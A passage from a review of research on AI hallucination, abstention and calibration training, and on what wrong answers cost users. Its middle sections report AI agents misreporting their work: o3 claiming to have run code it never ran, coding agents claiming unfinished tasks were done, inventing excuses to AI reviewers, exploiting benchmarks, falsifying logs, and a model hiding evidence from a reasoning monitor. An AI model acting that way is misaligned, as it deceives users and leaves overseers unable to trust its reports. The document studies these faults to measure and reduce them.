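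The opposite failure occurs when the model never abstains, because training then has no abstentions to reinforce. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the main reason reinforcement learning alone failed on open-ended questions.

On multiple-choice medical questions, the same approach cut Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3%. The model abstained on 41.0% of questions and answered 48.7% correctly. It can have answered at most 67.5% correctly before, so it lost at most 19 right answers per 100 questions while avoiding 22 wrong ones. The smaller Granite-3.3-2B was much less stable, going from almost never abstaining to always abstaining as the reward for an abstention rose from −0.5 to 0.3.

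*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives an abstention the same reward as a right answer. A model could earn the full reward by abstaining on every question, but the paper argues that keeping its right answers changes its behaviour less than that would. After this training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of PopQA, a set of factual questions, and on 27.5% of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

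### Calibration rewards

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model answer every question and state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. They set

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard way of grading forecasts.

Suppose the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right:

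| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Stating 30%, the accurate figure, gives the highest expected reward. The best possible expected reward for an answer with probability *p* of being right is *p*², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

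This second property depends on the weights. If the squared term counted double, an answer with an accurate 30% confidence would earn −0.12 on average. The model would score higher by writing an answer certain to be wrong and giving it zero confidence. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) says that correctness must have a greater weight than calibration. The equal weights that Damani and colleagues chose are the borderline case.

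The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and another on mathematics problems. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from HotpotQA to create uncertainty. The baseline was the same model trained only for correct answers. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, rather than the root mean square used for Humanity's Last Exam.

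| Training and test | Accuracy, ordinary → calibration reward (%) | Calibration error, ordinary → calibration reward (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same kind of question | 63.0 → 62.1 | 37 → 3 |
| HotpotQA, six other question sets | 53.9 → 56.2 | 46 → 21 |
| Mathematics, same kind of question | 72.9 → 72.7 | 26 → 10 |
| Mathematics, five other question sets | 52.5 → 50.9 | 49 → 25 |

With this method the model still answers every question, so nearly 38% of its HotpotQA answers were wrong. Users benefit only if they, or a program acting for them, discount answers with low confidence. The responses were also longer, averaging 249 tokens on HotpotQA instead of 92, because the model analysed its uncertainty. Without that analysis, the average fell to 113 tokens and the calibration error rose only to 9 points.

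Calibration was much worse on unfamiliar questions, where confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 21 points, a gap that could easily mislead a user. A separate classifier, trained to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right, did nearly as well as the new method in some tests. On mathematics, it matched the new method's 10-point calibration error and ranked right answers above wrong ones 78% of the time, compared with 67% for the new method. Retraining the answering model was therefore not clearly better than checking its answers with a second model.

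### Confessions after the answer

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to have a model report faults in an answer it has already given. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, then a leading reasoning model, to produce a second output called a confession. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores only the confession's honesty and completeness. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized in training for admitting a fault.

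In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put a word count after each sentence, but some of the counts were wrong. The first sentence, labeled 12, has 11 words. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, including hallucination, the model OpenAI trained to confess broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, not just those where it broke its instructions. If it broke them in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those. OpenAI also trained a control model without confessions, but the announcement includes no figures for it, so it is unclear how much the training helped.

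Another experiment used a weak judge to reward both the main answers and the confessions. During training, the main answers increasingly exploited the judge's mistakes and their true quality fell, but the confessions became more accurate. OpenAI suggests that a truthful account is easier to produce than an invented one that would convince the judge. If this result holds at larger scale, it would help with work that has no answer key.

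Confessions don't reduce how many answers the model gives or how many are wrong. Almost all the missed faults occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake. The method is therefore best suited to faults the model can recognise, such as skipping a test, and is weaker against invented facts or flawed proofs that the model judges correct.

### Training the model or selecting its answers

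Terven and colleagues compared training a model to abstain with filtering the answers of the unchanged model. They used Qwen3-14B on short factual questions, with required confidence levels of 65% and 85%.

For the first approach, the researchers trained the model with a reward based on the required confidence. For the second, the unchanged model wrote an answer and then judged whether it was true or false. A formula fitted to 500 other questions converted this judgment into a probability, and the system showed the answer only if the probability exceeded the required confidence. They also trained a copy of the model on 8,000 examples to recognise right answers, and used this selector in place of the model's own judgment.

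The results below are for 2,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. They are averages over both confidence levels, calculated from the published error rates and shares of questions answered.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the required confidence | 45.3 | 34.1 | 20.6 |
| Model trained to abstain (best of four variants) | 21.5 | 6.1 | 72.4 |
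| Original model's calibrated judgment | 15.6 | 4.6 | 79.8 |
| Trained selector | 26.4 | 4.5 | 69.1 |

The selector gave about 11 more right answers than the calibrated judgment, with almost the same number of wrong ones. Compared with the original model, it withheld about 30 wrong answers and about 19 right ones. This trade is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is above roughly 0.64.

All four reinforcement learning variants gave far fewer wrong answers than the original model. Terven and colleagues call the reinforcement learning results inconclusive because the differences between the variants changed direction from one training run to another. Comparing reinforcement learning with the selector isn't fair, because the selector learned from 2,000 questions and reinforcement learning used only 504. Still, the selector took less time to train. Its three runs took under two hours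 in total, compared with nearly 24 hours for the 12 reinforcement learning runs.

On NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine, the selector answered only 9.5% of the questions and got 43% of those wrong. Its average score was below zero, so always abstaining would have been better. The answer key was part of the problem, as a human review of 150 responses from both question sets found 40 right answers that automatic marking had counted as wrong. Correcting these errors still didn't show that the selector was better than always abstaining. The researchers had fitted its probabilities on TriviaQA, and its estimates of when to answer didn't transfer reliably to NQ-Open.

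### Evidence from hard and long tasks

Calibration rewards and training on unanswerable problems are the remedies with the best evidence on hard questions. Both experiments used multi-step mathematics problems, and Song and colleagues included olympiad problems that their models solved at most a quarter of the time. But the answers in both experiments were short enough to check against an answer key. The TriviaQA and NQ-Open experiment is much less like long tasks, because it limited responses to 32 tokens during reinforcement learning.

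Of the remedies in this section, only confession training was tried on a leading model. It was tested on several kinds of misbehaviour, but OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept with limited computation and data. The evidence that training a model can lead people to accept more of its errors comes from the conditions closest to ordinary work, because people had up to ten minutes to test whole programs. However, the programs were short, with a limit of 384 tokens.

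*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) extends abstention rewards to search agents, which look up information over several steps. If the agent's estimated chance of answering correctly is *p*, it receives a reward of 1 − *p* for abstaining, adjusted if it abstains too often or too rarely. Without that adjustment, answering has the higher expected reward when *p* is above one half. The reward still depends on comparing one final answer with a known correct answer.

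A long proof or programming project rarely has an answer key, and a partly complete response may still be useful. None of these experiments trained a model to stop partway through such work and report what it couldn't finish, or measured whether doing so would save the user time.

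## False reports of finished work by deployed assistants

A programmer who hands a long job to a coding agent may see only the report it writes at the end. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) describes companies promoting agents that can write and ship code overnight, unsupervised. When such an agent gives a false report, it can be confabulating about its own actions. A lack of information is rarely the cause, because the record of the agent's commands shows what it did.

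### Code that o3 never ran

In April 2025, the nonprofit research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, about a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release. Testers had noticed that o3 claimed to have run code, although their version had no tool to do so. Transluce then gathered more than a thousand conversations, some with prompts written by people and others held by language-model agents, which asked for work that needs a computer and questioned the answers. The researchers used analysis software to search the transcripts for similar claims.

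In some conversations, o3 wrote that it had run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. In another, a user asked for a large random prime number and questioned the one o3 gave. o3 replied that it had checked the number with a program, and included the program's supposed output. When the user pointed out that the number was divisible by 3, o3 acknowledged that it wasn't prime but still claimed to have run the program, writing that it had copied the number incorrectly and that the real prime was lost.

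Snowballing probably contributes to such exchanges, because the first false claim stays in the conversation. Transluce suggested another cause that is specific to reasoning models. OpenAI removed o3's earlier reasoning from the conversation before each new turn, so when a user asked how it had got a number, the model no longer had access to that reasoning. It produced a plausible account instead of saying so. Transluce also suggested that o3 had learned to use a code runner in training and continued to describe using one when it had none. Both ideas are reasonable, but testing them would require training the model differently.

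The transcripts can't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the agents were looking for false claims and pressed the model when they found one. The released o3 could also run code in ChatGPT, so some of its claims there would have been true. But OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on GPT-5's testing and risks, that o3 sometimes invented past experiences and claimed to have taken actions or finished tasks when it had not.

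### Deleted images and broken tools

OpenAI measured the problem by giving models tasks that they couldn't complete. In one test, it deleted all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. The right response was to say that there was no chart to read. In a second test, the model's web browsing tools were switched off or returned errors. A third used coding tasks with an obstacle that the agent couldn't remove, such as missing network access.

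| Test | o3, deceptive responses (%) | GPT-5 Thinking, deceptive responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted images | 87 | 9 |
| Broken browsing tools | 61 | 11 |
| Impossible coding tasks | 47 | 17 |

OpenAI calls a response deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. That definition doesn't require intent, so it includes ordinary confabulation. The 87% figure therefore doesn't mean that o3 was trying to fool people about the charts.

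A chart in the GPT-5 launch video gave a different figure for the coding test. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess*, the chart labeled GPT-5's rate as 50%, slightly above o3's 47.4%, but drew o3's bar about three times as high. Those heights fit the 17% in the system card, so the 50% label was probably wrong.

The improvement from o3 to GPT-5 is large, but OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on the same three types of situation, rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't finish. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, which covers many other unanswerable questions. GPT-5 abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, compared with 44% for o3. The training therefore seems to have worked best on situations like the ones it included.

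OpenAI examined a large set of conversations chosen to represent real use. A monitor read the models' reasoning and flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's as deceptive. On an internal set of labeled conversations, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. If both figures held in real use, the true rates would be about 4.6% and 2.0%. The true rates would be lower if deception was more common in the labeled set than in real use, because a larger share of flags are wrong when deception is rarer. The flags also covered minor faults, such as leaving out citations that the instructions required.

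### System cards in 2026

OpenAI repeated its deception tests for the *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card in March 2026. It added two behaviours to the tests that it had seen in GPT-5.1 Thinking: asking for unnecessary confirmations and using a calculator tool to avoid citing sources.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That category includes more than false reports, so false claims of finished work could have fallen by more than half, or hardly at all.

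Astra was also less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the monitor relied on that reasoning, flags may have fallen partly because there was less evidence for it to detect. OpenAI found the clearest evasion when it instructed the model to evade monitoring, so this is a reason for caution rather than evidence that Astra hides its failures from ordinary users. The AI newsletter Transformer reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra, told OpenAI that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the model so often recognised that it was being tested.

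Anthropic's results are mixed too. *Section 4a*, an online summary of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that misleading claims about the model's own actions fell dramatically. So did "input hallucinations", in which a model describes a file or other input it never received, much as o3 did with the deleted charts. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, from the same set of summaries, reports that Mythos Preview had the best results of any Claude model on nearly every honesty measure. But in July 2026, Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which a later model, Claude Opus 5, confidently stated an answer while unsure of it. Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but hallucinated factual claims slightly more often.

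These results shouldn't be compared directly, since each company designs its own tests and decides what to publish. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune, for example, that the Astra card doesn't give the number of items in OpenAI's internal hallucination test (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, 2026). Without such details, outsiders can't tell how precise a score is or whether the test resembles their own work.

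### Overselling work that is hard to check

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved much worse in his own work than he had expected from Anthropic's system cards. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, he describes agents that stopped early, claimed to have finished and played down problems. This happened mostly on large or difficult tasks whose results a program couldn't easily check.

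For example, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can work on other things while it waits for a slow operation. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. It also skipped the testing and a feature for interrupting the program. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the agent presented keeping the old functions as a deliberate choice for "backward compatibility". On another occasion, an agent ran a script to set up new computers, got error messages and told Greenblatt that the job was done.

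When he asked directly whether the agent had completed all the instructions, it typically said at once that it hadn't, whereas o3 defended its prime number. Confession training tries to produce such admissions without the user having to ask. Agents were less forthcoming with other AI systems. When an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, the agents often made up excuses, such as time limits that didn't exist, and the reviewers often accepted them.

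Greenblatt also tried making the agent output a fixed statement that the work was complete before it could stop. The agent sometimes output the statement when the work wasn't complete. A combination of checklists, reviewers and smaller tasks eventually mostly fixed the problem, but slowed the work.

Other users described similar experiences in comments on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. One said that several times a week Opus 4.6 broke a test and then called it a "pre-existing failure", almost always without checking whether the test had passed before. Another quoted Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who had used Claude to write a paper. Schwartz had asked for a plot with an uncertainty band that combined three sources of error. Claude left out one source because it made the band too wide, then adjusted the curve to look smoother. It had found no more mistakes when he asked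 it to look for them, so asking directly doesn't always expose the problem. Schwartz concluded that he would have to check every step himself.

Agents can oversell their work to other people as well as to the user. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a project in which agents from several companies work on open-ended goals. One of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, invented testimonials from teachers and usage numbers for its emails. GPT-5 also made up endorsements, though it sent only seven emails. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven as well, all truthful.

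Accounts like these come from people who noticed a problem and wrote about it, so they don't show how common it is. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study inspired by Greenblatt's post, estimated that severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of sessions in SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions. At that rate, a programmer who starts ten sessions a day would run into a severe case about every five or six working days. The figure can't be used to rank models, because each model worked on a different, non-random part of the data.

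Greenblatt saw far higher rates of a related fault, cheating. He found that Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time on some types of very hard task. The two results are compatible because he often leaves agents to work alone on tasks near the limit of their ability. He expects far fewer problems in ordinary programming with a person closely involved.

In another comment on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an employee of an AI developer accepted Greenblatt's description and said that the behaviour was more common than they had thought. But they argued that current models follow learned habits that make results look better, without planning to mislead anyone, and generally admit mistakes when asked. Greenblatt agreed that models generally admit mistakes when asked, but was less sure that they never try to cover them up.

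A third commenter pointed out that Anthropic had claimed improvements in many of the behaviours described in the post when it announced Claude Opus 4.7. Greenblatt thought it about 70% likely that these behaviours would be greatly reduced within a year, even on tasks that were just as hard for the newer models. He expected similar faults to persist in work that even experts struggle to judge, where neither users nor developers can easily detect them.

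### Invention, exploited tests and deliberate deception

In one test from *Why do models task game*, a study mainly of the model DeepSeek v4 Pro, an agent has to make a dashboard's charts draw in under 150 milliseconds. If the agent reports a time of 140 milliseconds without running the benchmark, it has invented the result. If it instead changes the program so that the benchmark times an empty chart, it has exploited the scoring. The 140 milliseconds may then be a real measurement, but the charts people use are no faster. Either report is also deliberate deception if the agent knows the charts are still slow and words the report to hide this.

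A record of the agent's commands would reveal the invented time, and reading the changed code or running a second, hidden benchmark would reveal the empty chart. None of these checks would show what the agent knew when it wrote the report.

One way to test whether a model had the correct information when it gave a false report is to ask for the same fact under different prompts. If it answers correctly under one prompt and falsely under another, it probably didn't lack the information. An admission after the work is over is weaker evidence. The agent can reread the conversation and see that steps are missing, as any reader could, even if its computation hadn't registered this when it claimed success.

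Researchers can also vary the model's incentive to give a false report. Apollo Research found in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 falsified logs in 3.4% of cases when the prompt stated its goal weakly and in 21% when the wording was strong. Only the emphasis on the goal changed, so missing knowledge can't easily explain the difference. By contrast, o3 once claimed to have needed a weekend to read documents that it had processed in 36 seconds. A user would have preferred the faster time, so the claim makes little sense as a lie told for approval. It looks more like an imitation of what a person would say after the same work.

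A model's written reasoning can reveal a plan to mislead, but it often doesn't show whether a false report was deliberate. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up its usage numbers, it wrote in its reasoning only that growth figures would "demonstrate relevance". That explains why it included numbers, but not whether it represented them as false. Internal activity may provide better evidence. According to *Section 4a*, Anthropic found representations of concealment active in Mythos Preview while the model broke rules, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of it. Such a representation could also be active just because the model is processing a situation that involves concealment, so researchers would have to suppress it and see whether the false report disappears.

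The faults may still share a cause. *Why do models task game* found that rates of exploiting the coding task were related to rates of confident answers about a command-line tool that doesn't exist. Models may have a general tendency to produce whatever looks like success. Alternatively, some developers may put more effort into honesty than others, which would improve both results even if the faults had separate causes. A developer could distinguish between these explanations by training a model only to admit ignorance about invented tools, then measuring whether it also stops exploiting benchmarks.

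## What wrong answers cost the people who use them

A simple model can express the harm from a false answer in minutes, whether the user catches it or it stays in the finished work. Experiments on consultants, doctors and other users give some idea of how often people catch wrong answers and how much they check.

### The time spent on failed answers

Let *H* be the time a task takes by hand, *M* the time it takes to get an answer from the AI, and *V* the time it takes to check that answer. Let *w* be the probability that the answer is usable. A user who tries the AI once, checks the answer and does the task by hand if it fails spends on average

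*M* + *V* + (1 − *w*)*H*

Suppose a hard task takes 60 minutes by hand. With AI, prompting takes 5 minutes, checking the answer takes 40, and half the answers are usable. When an answer isn't usable, the user has to do the task by hand, which adds an average of 30 minutes. The average total is 5 + 40 + 30 = 75 minutes, 15 minutes longer than doing the task without AI.

Now suppose that the same model abstains whenever its answer would have been wrong. The user still has to do half the tasks by hand, but has nothing to check in those cases. The average becomes

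*M* + *wV* + (1 − *w*)*H* = 5 + 20 + 30 = 55 minutes

Both totals include 30 minutes of work by hand because of the model's inability. Confabulation accounts for the 20-minute difference between them, (1 − *w*)*V*, which turns a saving of 5 minutes into a loss of 15.

Real models can't abstain so precisely. Compared with an abstention, a wrong answer wastes 40 minutes of this user's time on checking, while a right one saves 20 minutes, the difference between doing the task by hand and checking the answer. The error penalty is therefore 40/20, or 2, and the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above two thirds. For any user who always checks and catches every error, this threshold is *V*/*H*, the checking time divided by the time the task takes by hand. It was one in six in the earlier examples, where checking took 10 minutes. A model should abstain far more readily on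 a proof that takes almost as long to check as to write.

### OpenAI's GDPval estimates

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used the same formula to estimate how much time OpenAI's models could save professionals. The GDPval test is built from legal documents, spreadsheets, engineering designs and other real work from 44 occupations. For 220 of its tasks, experts in each occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which.

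In these estimates, *w* is the share of comparisons in which the experts preferred the model's work. The average task took 404 minutes by hand, and reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes. *M* is only the model's running time, about 4.5 minutes for GPT-5, and excludes the time to write the prompt. The last three columns show speed relative to an expert working alone.

| Model | Preferred to the expert's work (%) | No checking or redoing | Try once, then redo failures | Retry until satisfactory |
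|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5 | 327x | 0.87x | 0.46x |
| o4-mini | 29.1 | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| o3 | 35.2 | 161x | 1.08x | 1.28x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0 | 90x | 1.12x | 1.39x |

GPT-5 produces a draft 90 times as fast as an expert, but checking every draft and redoing the failures reduces the gain to 12%. With GPT-4o, the expert would have taken longer than without AI. Trying the AI saves time only if the share of drafts that pass the check is greater than the time needed to produce and check a draft, divided by the time the expert needs to do the task alone. For GPT-5, that threshold is about 28%. o4-mini, whose drafts pass 29.1% of the time, barely saves any time.

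The last column assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, so the average total is (*M* + *V*)/*w*. On a hard task, a model may repeat the same mistake, and each retry adds checking time without bringing the user closer to an answer. But Patwardhan and colleagues point out that users would improve their prompts and get faster at reviewing, so retries could go better than the formula predicts.

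Much of the time lost in these estimates comes from problems other than confabulation. GPT-5 lost comparisons mainly because of formatting errors, although all the models sometimes hallucinated data or miscalculated. When other experts rated the losing work, they most often called it acceptable but weaker than the human version. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic". If only work in those two categories had to be redone, the gain from GPT-5 would be about 2.2x instead of 1.12x.

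*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, puts the estimated gain for one try between 1.12x, if the expert redoes every rejected draft from scratch, and 3.56x, if corrections take no time. The upper limit, 404/(4.5 + 109), doesn't depend on the quality of the drafts, so even a perfect model running at the same speed couldn't exceed it unless experts spent less time on review.

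All of these figures are calculated, because nobody timed experts doing the tasks with AI. The experts reported how long the work took them without AI, and other experts validated those times. The review time comes from graders comparing finished work, and a user checking a draft they requested might need more or less time. The averages also hide that models did best on tasks of up to two hours and steadily worse on longer ones, where users have the most time to save.

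### Errors that users miss

So far, the user has caught every failure. If the user catches only a share *d* of them, and each missed error later costs *C* minutes, the average total becomes

*M* + *V* + (1 − *w*)[*dH* + (1 − *d*)*C*]

The table applies this to the 60-minute task, with half the answers usable and each missed error taking up ten hours later. The recorded time does not include those later hours.

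| Way of working | Checking time per answer (minutes) | Failures caught (%) | Recorded time (minutes) | Total with later cost (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful check that catches everything | 40 | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| Careful check that misses some errors | 40 | 80 | 69 | 129 |
| Quick skim | 5 | 20 | 16 | 256 |
| Careful check, model abstains on failures | 40 | No false answers | 55 | 55 |

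A user who skims the model's answers appears to work almost four times as fast as someone without AI, but takes more than four times as long once the time lost to missed errors is included.

The time needed to fix a missed error later is usually the hardest number to obtain. Lijo avoids guessing it by calculating a break-even value, which is the time saved per task divided by the number of extra errors per task. The user who skims saves 44 minutes and lets through 0.4 errors, so AI saves time overall only if a missed error takes less than 110 minutes to fix. Counting extra errors also allows for the mistakes people make without AI, which the formula above omits.

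### Consultants with a task beyond GPT-4

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, gave consultants a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that GPT-4 handled badly. The consultants had to recommend a course of action and justify it in a memo, drawing on interview comments and financial data, according to MIT Sloan. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 plus an overview of how to prompt it. Lijo calculated the break-even costs from the published results:

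| Group | Correct (%) | Average time (minutes) | Break-even cost of a wrong answer (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5 | 37.7 | |
| GPT-4 | 70.6 | 30.9 | 49 |
| GPT-4 with overview | 60.0 | 26.2 | 47 |

Both groups with GPT-4 finished sooner and were wrong more often. A study that recorded only time would have reported a productivity gain of up to 30%. But AI was worth using on this task only if somebody could find and correct a wrong recommendation in less than about 48 minutes, only slightly longer than the task took without AI. Most business decisions take longer than that to reverse.

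Dell'Acqua told MIT Sloan that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". The results fit that explanation, but the accuracy figures alone don't show how many wrong answers the consultants caught. In the group with the overview, 40% of the final answers were wrong. Assuming the consultants added no mistakes of their own, they would have caught 60% of GPT-4's errors if it was always wrong, but only 20% if it was wrong half the time. Lijo adds that participants may have checked little because mistakes in an experiment had few consequences for them, in which case they didn't necessarily trust GPT-4 too much.

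The researchers chose the task because GPT-4 was bad at it, so the result doesn't show how often consultants face such tasks. Current models are far more capable, so a repeat of the experiment would probably need a harder task to produce the same effect.

### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All the doctors had the same AI, but only some received wrong advice.

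All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the doctors received the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

The doctors who received the original advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received the planted errors. After adjustment, the gap was 18.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6). A broader score for diagnostic reasoning, which also covered the doctors' use of evidence and choice of next steps, was 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the planted errors.

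These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because three of the six cases had no planted error. If both groups did equally well on those three, the unadjusted gap of 14.4 points corresponds to a drop of about 29 points on the three cases with errors, from roughly 90% to 62%. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the others never saw the errors, accuracy on those cases fell by about 41 points among participants who consulted it.

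The trial is strong evidence that wrong answers themselves harm even trained users who are free to ignore them. It had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision much more likely, and wrong advice pushed accuracy well below the baseline without AI.

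Experience offers some protection. Another review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms for signs of cancer on a standard scale. They saw suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right (%) | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong (%) |
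|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were categories with no persuasive explanation, so people can defer to a machine even without fluent text. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes the problem worse, but found no study that tested this directly.

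Neither experiment gives a general value for *d*, because the researchers chose the errors and how often they occurred. A model's own errors may be easier or harder to recognise.

### Fluent explanations and overconfident users

Users could spend much less time checking answers if wrong ones looked different from right ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared a model's internal confidence with readers' confidence in its answers.

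For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured confidence as the probability that GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, a Google model, gave to the letter it chose. For short trivia answers, they asked GPT-4o mini whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Participants then read the question and the model's explanation, without seeing the model's confidence, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

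Steyvers and colleagues defined two gaps between a model and the people who read its answers. The calibration gap is the difference in how reliable their confidence is, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well they can tell right answers from wrong ones. Both gaps were present when readers saw the models' ordinary explanations, and readers tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

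The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right. That makes the results more relevant to hard tasks than to everyday questions. However, most participants weren't experts in the subjects and had to rely heavily on the explanation. A specialist might notice more errors, although the results from the doctors and radiologists suggest that expertise isn't enough.

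People can also misjudge the work they produce with AI. In the first study in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. According to *The ChatGPT confidence gap*, an online article about the research, AI users typically thought they had solved about 17 but had solved about 13. They still scored higher than people working alone.

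Participants had a reason to estimate carefully because the researchers promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. In this experiment, AI improved people's work but left them with a poor idea of how many errors remained. Some of those errors were presumably the participants' own, so the four-problem gap doesn't measure only trust in the AI's wrong answers.

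### How much checking is worthwhile

Someone who underestimates the number of errors will probably check too little. Lijo works out the cost by treating checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it in *V* minutes is

1 − e^(−*V*/κ)

where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there. An error that the user finds costs *R* minutes to repair, and one that the user misses costs *C* minutes later. The user should keep checking for as long as another minute is expected to save more than a minute of later work. If *q* is the share of drafts that contain an error, this gives

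*V* = κ ln(*q*/*q*₀), where *q*₀ = κ/(*C* − *R*)

Below an error rate of *q*₀, checking isn't worth the time. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it costs 600. The value of *q*₀ is then 5/590, or 0.85%. The formula gives these results for three models of different quality:

| Drafts with an error (%) | Best checking time (minutes) | Finished work with an error (%) |
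|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20.4 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Reducing the model's errors from 50% to 5% saves 11.5 minutes of checking but doesn't make the finished work more reliable, because the user takes the whole benefit as saved time. Making errors easier to find, for example by showing sources, lowers κ and does improve the finished work. This suggests developers could help users with hard tasks by making the output easier to verify, even if the model fails just as often.

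A user who thinks the model errs a tenth as often as it does spends about 12 minutes less on checking per task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the time lost later to missed errors is included. Excessive caution wastes much less time. A user who thinks the model errs ten times as often as it does loses only 7 minutes. Smaller misjudgements also do much less damage. Participants in the study by Fernandes and colleagues thought about 15% of their answers were wrong, when about 35% were. In Lijo's example, a misjudgement of that size would waste about 2.4 minutes per task.

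The exact figures depend on the assumed pattern of search, but trusting the model too much never reduced the number of missed errors under the other patterns Lijo tried.

Doubting an answer is also different from checking it. *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how consumers respond to chatbot hallucinations, found that studies often confuse scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong) with verification (consulting a source to check it). Reliance, which means using the answer in a decision, is different from both. The confidence ratings collected by Steyvers and colleagues measure scepticism, whereas the doctors' diagnoses show reliance. A doctor might have doubted a recommendation and still followed it because checking would have taken too long. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports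 that users are more likely to defer to an AI when its output is harder to verify, as it usually is on hard tasks.

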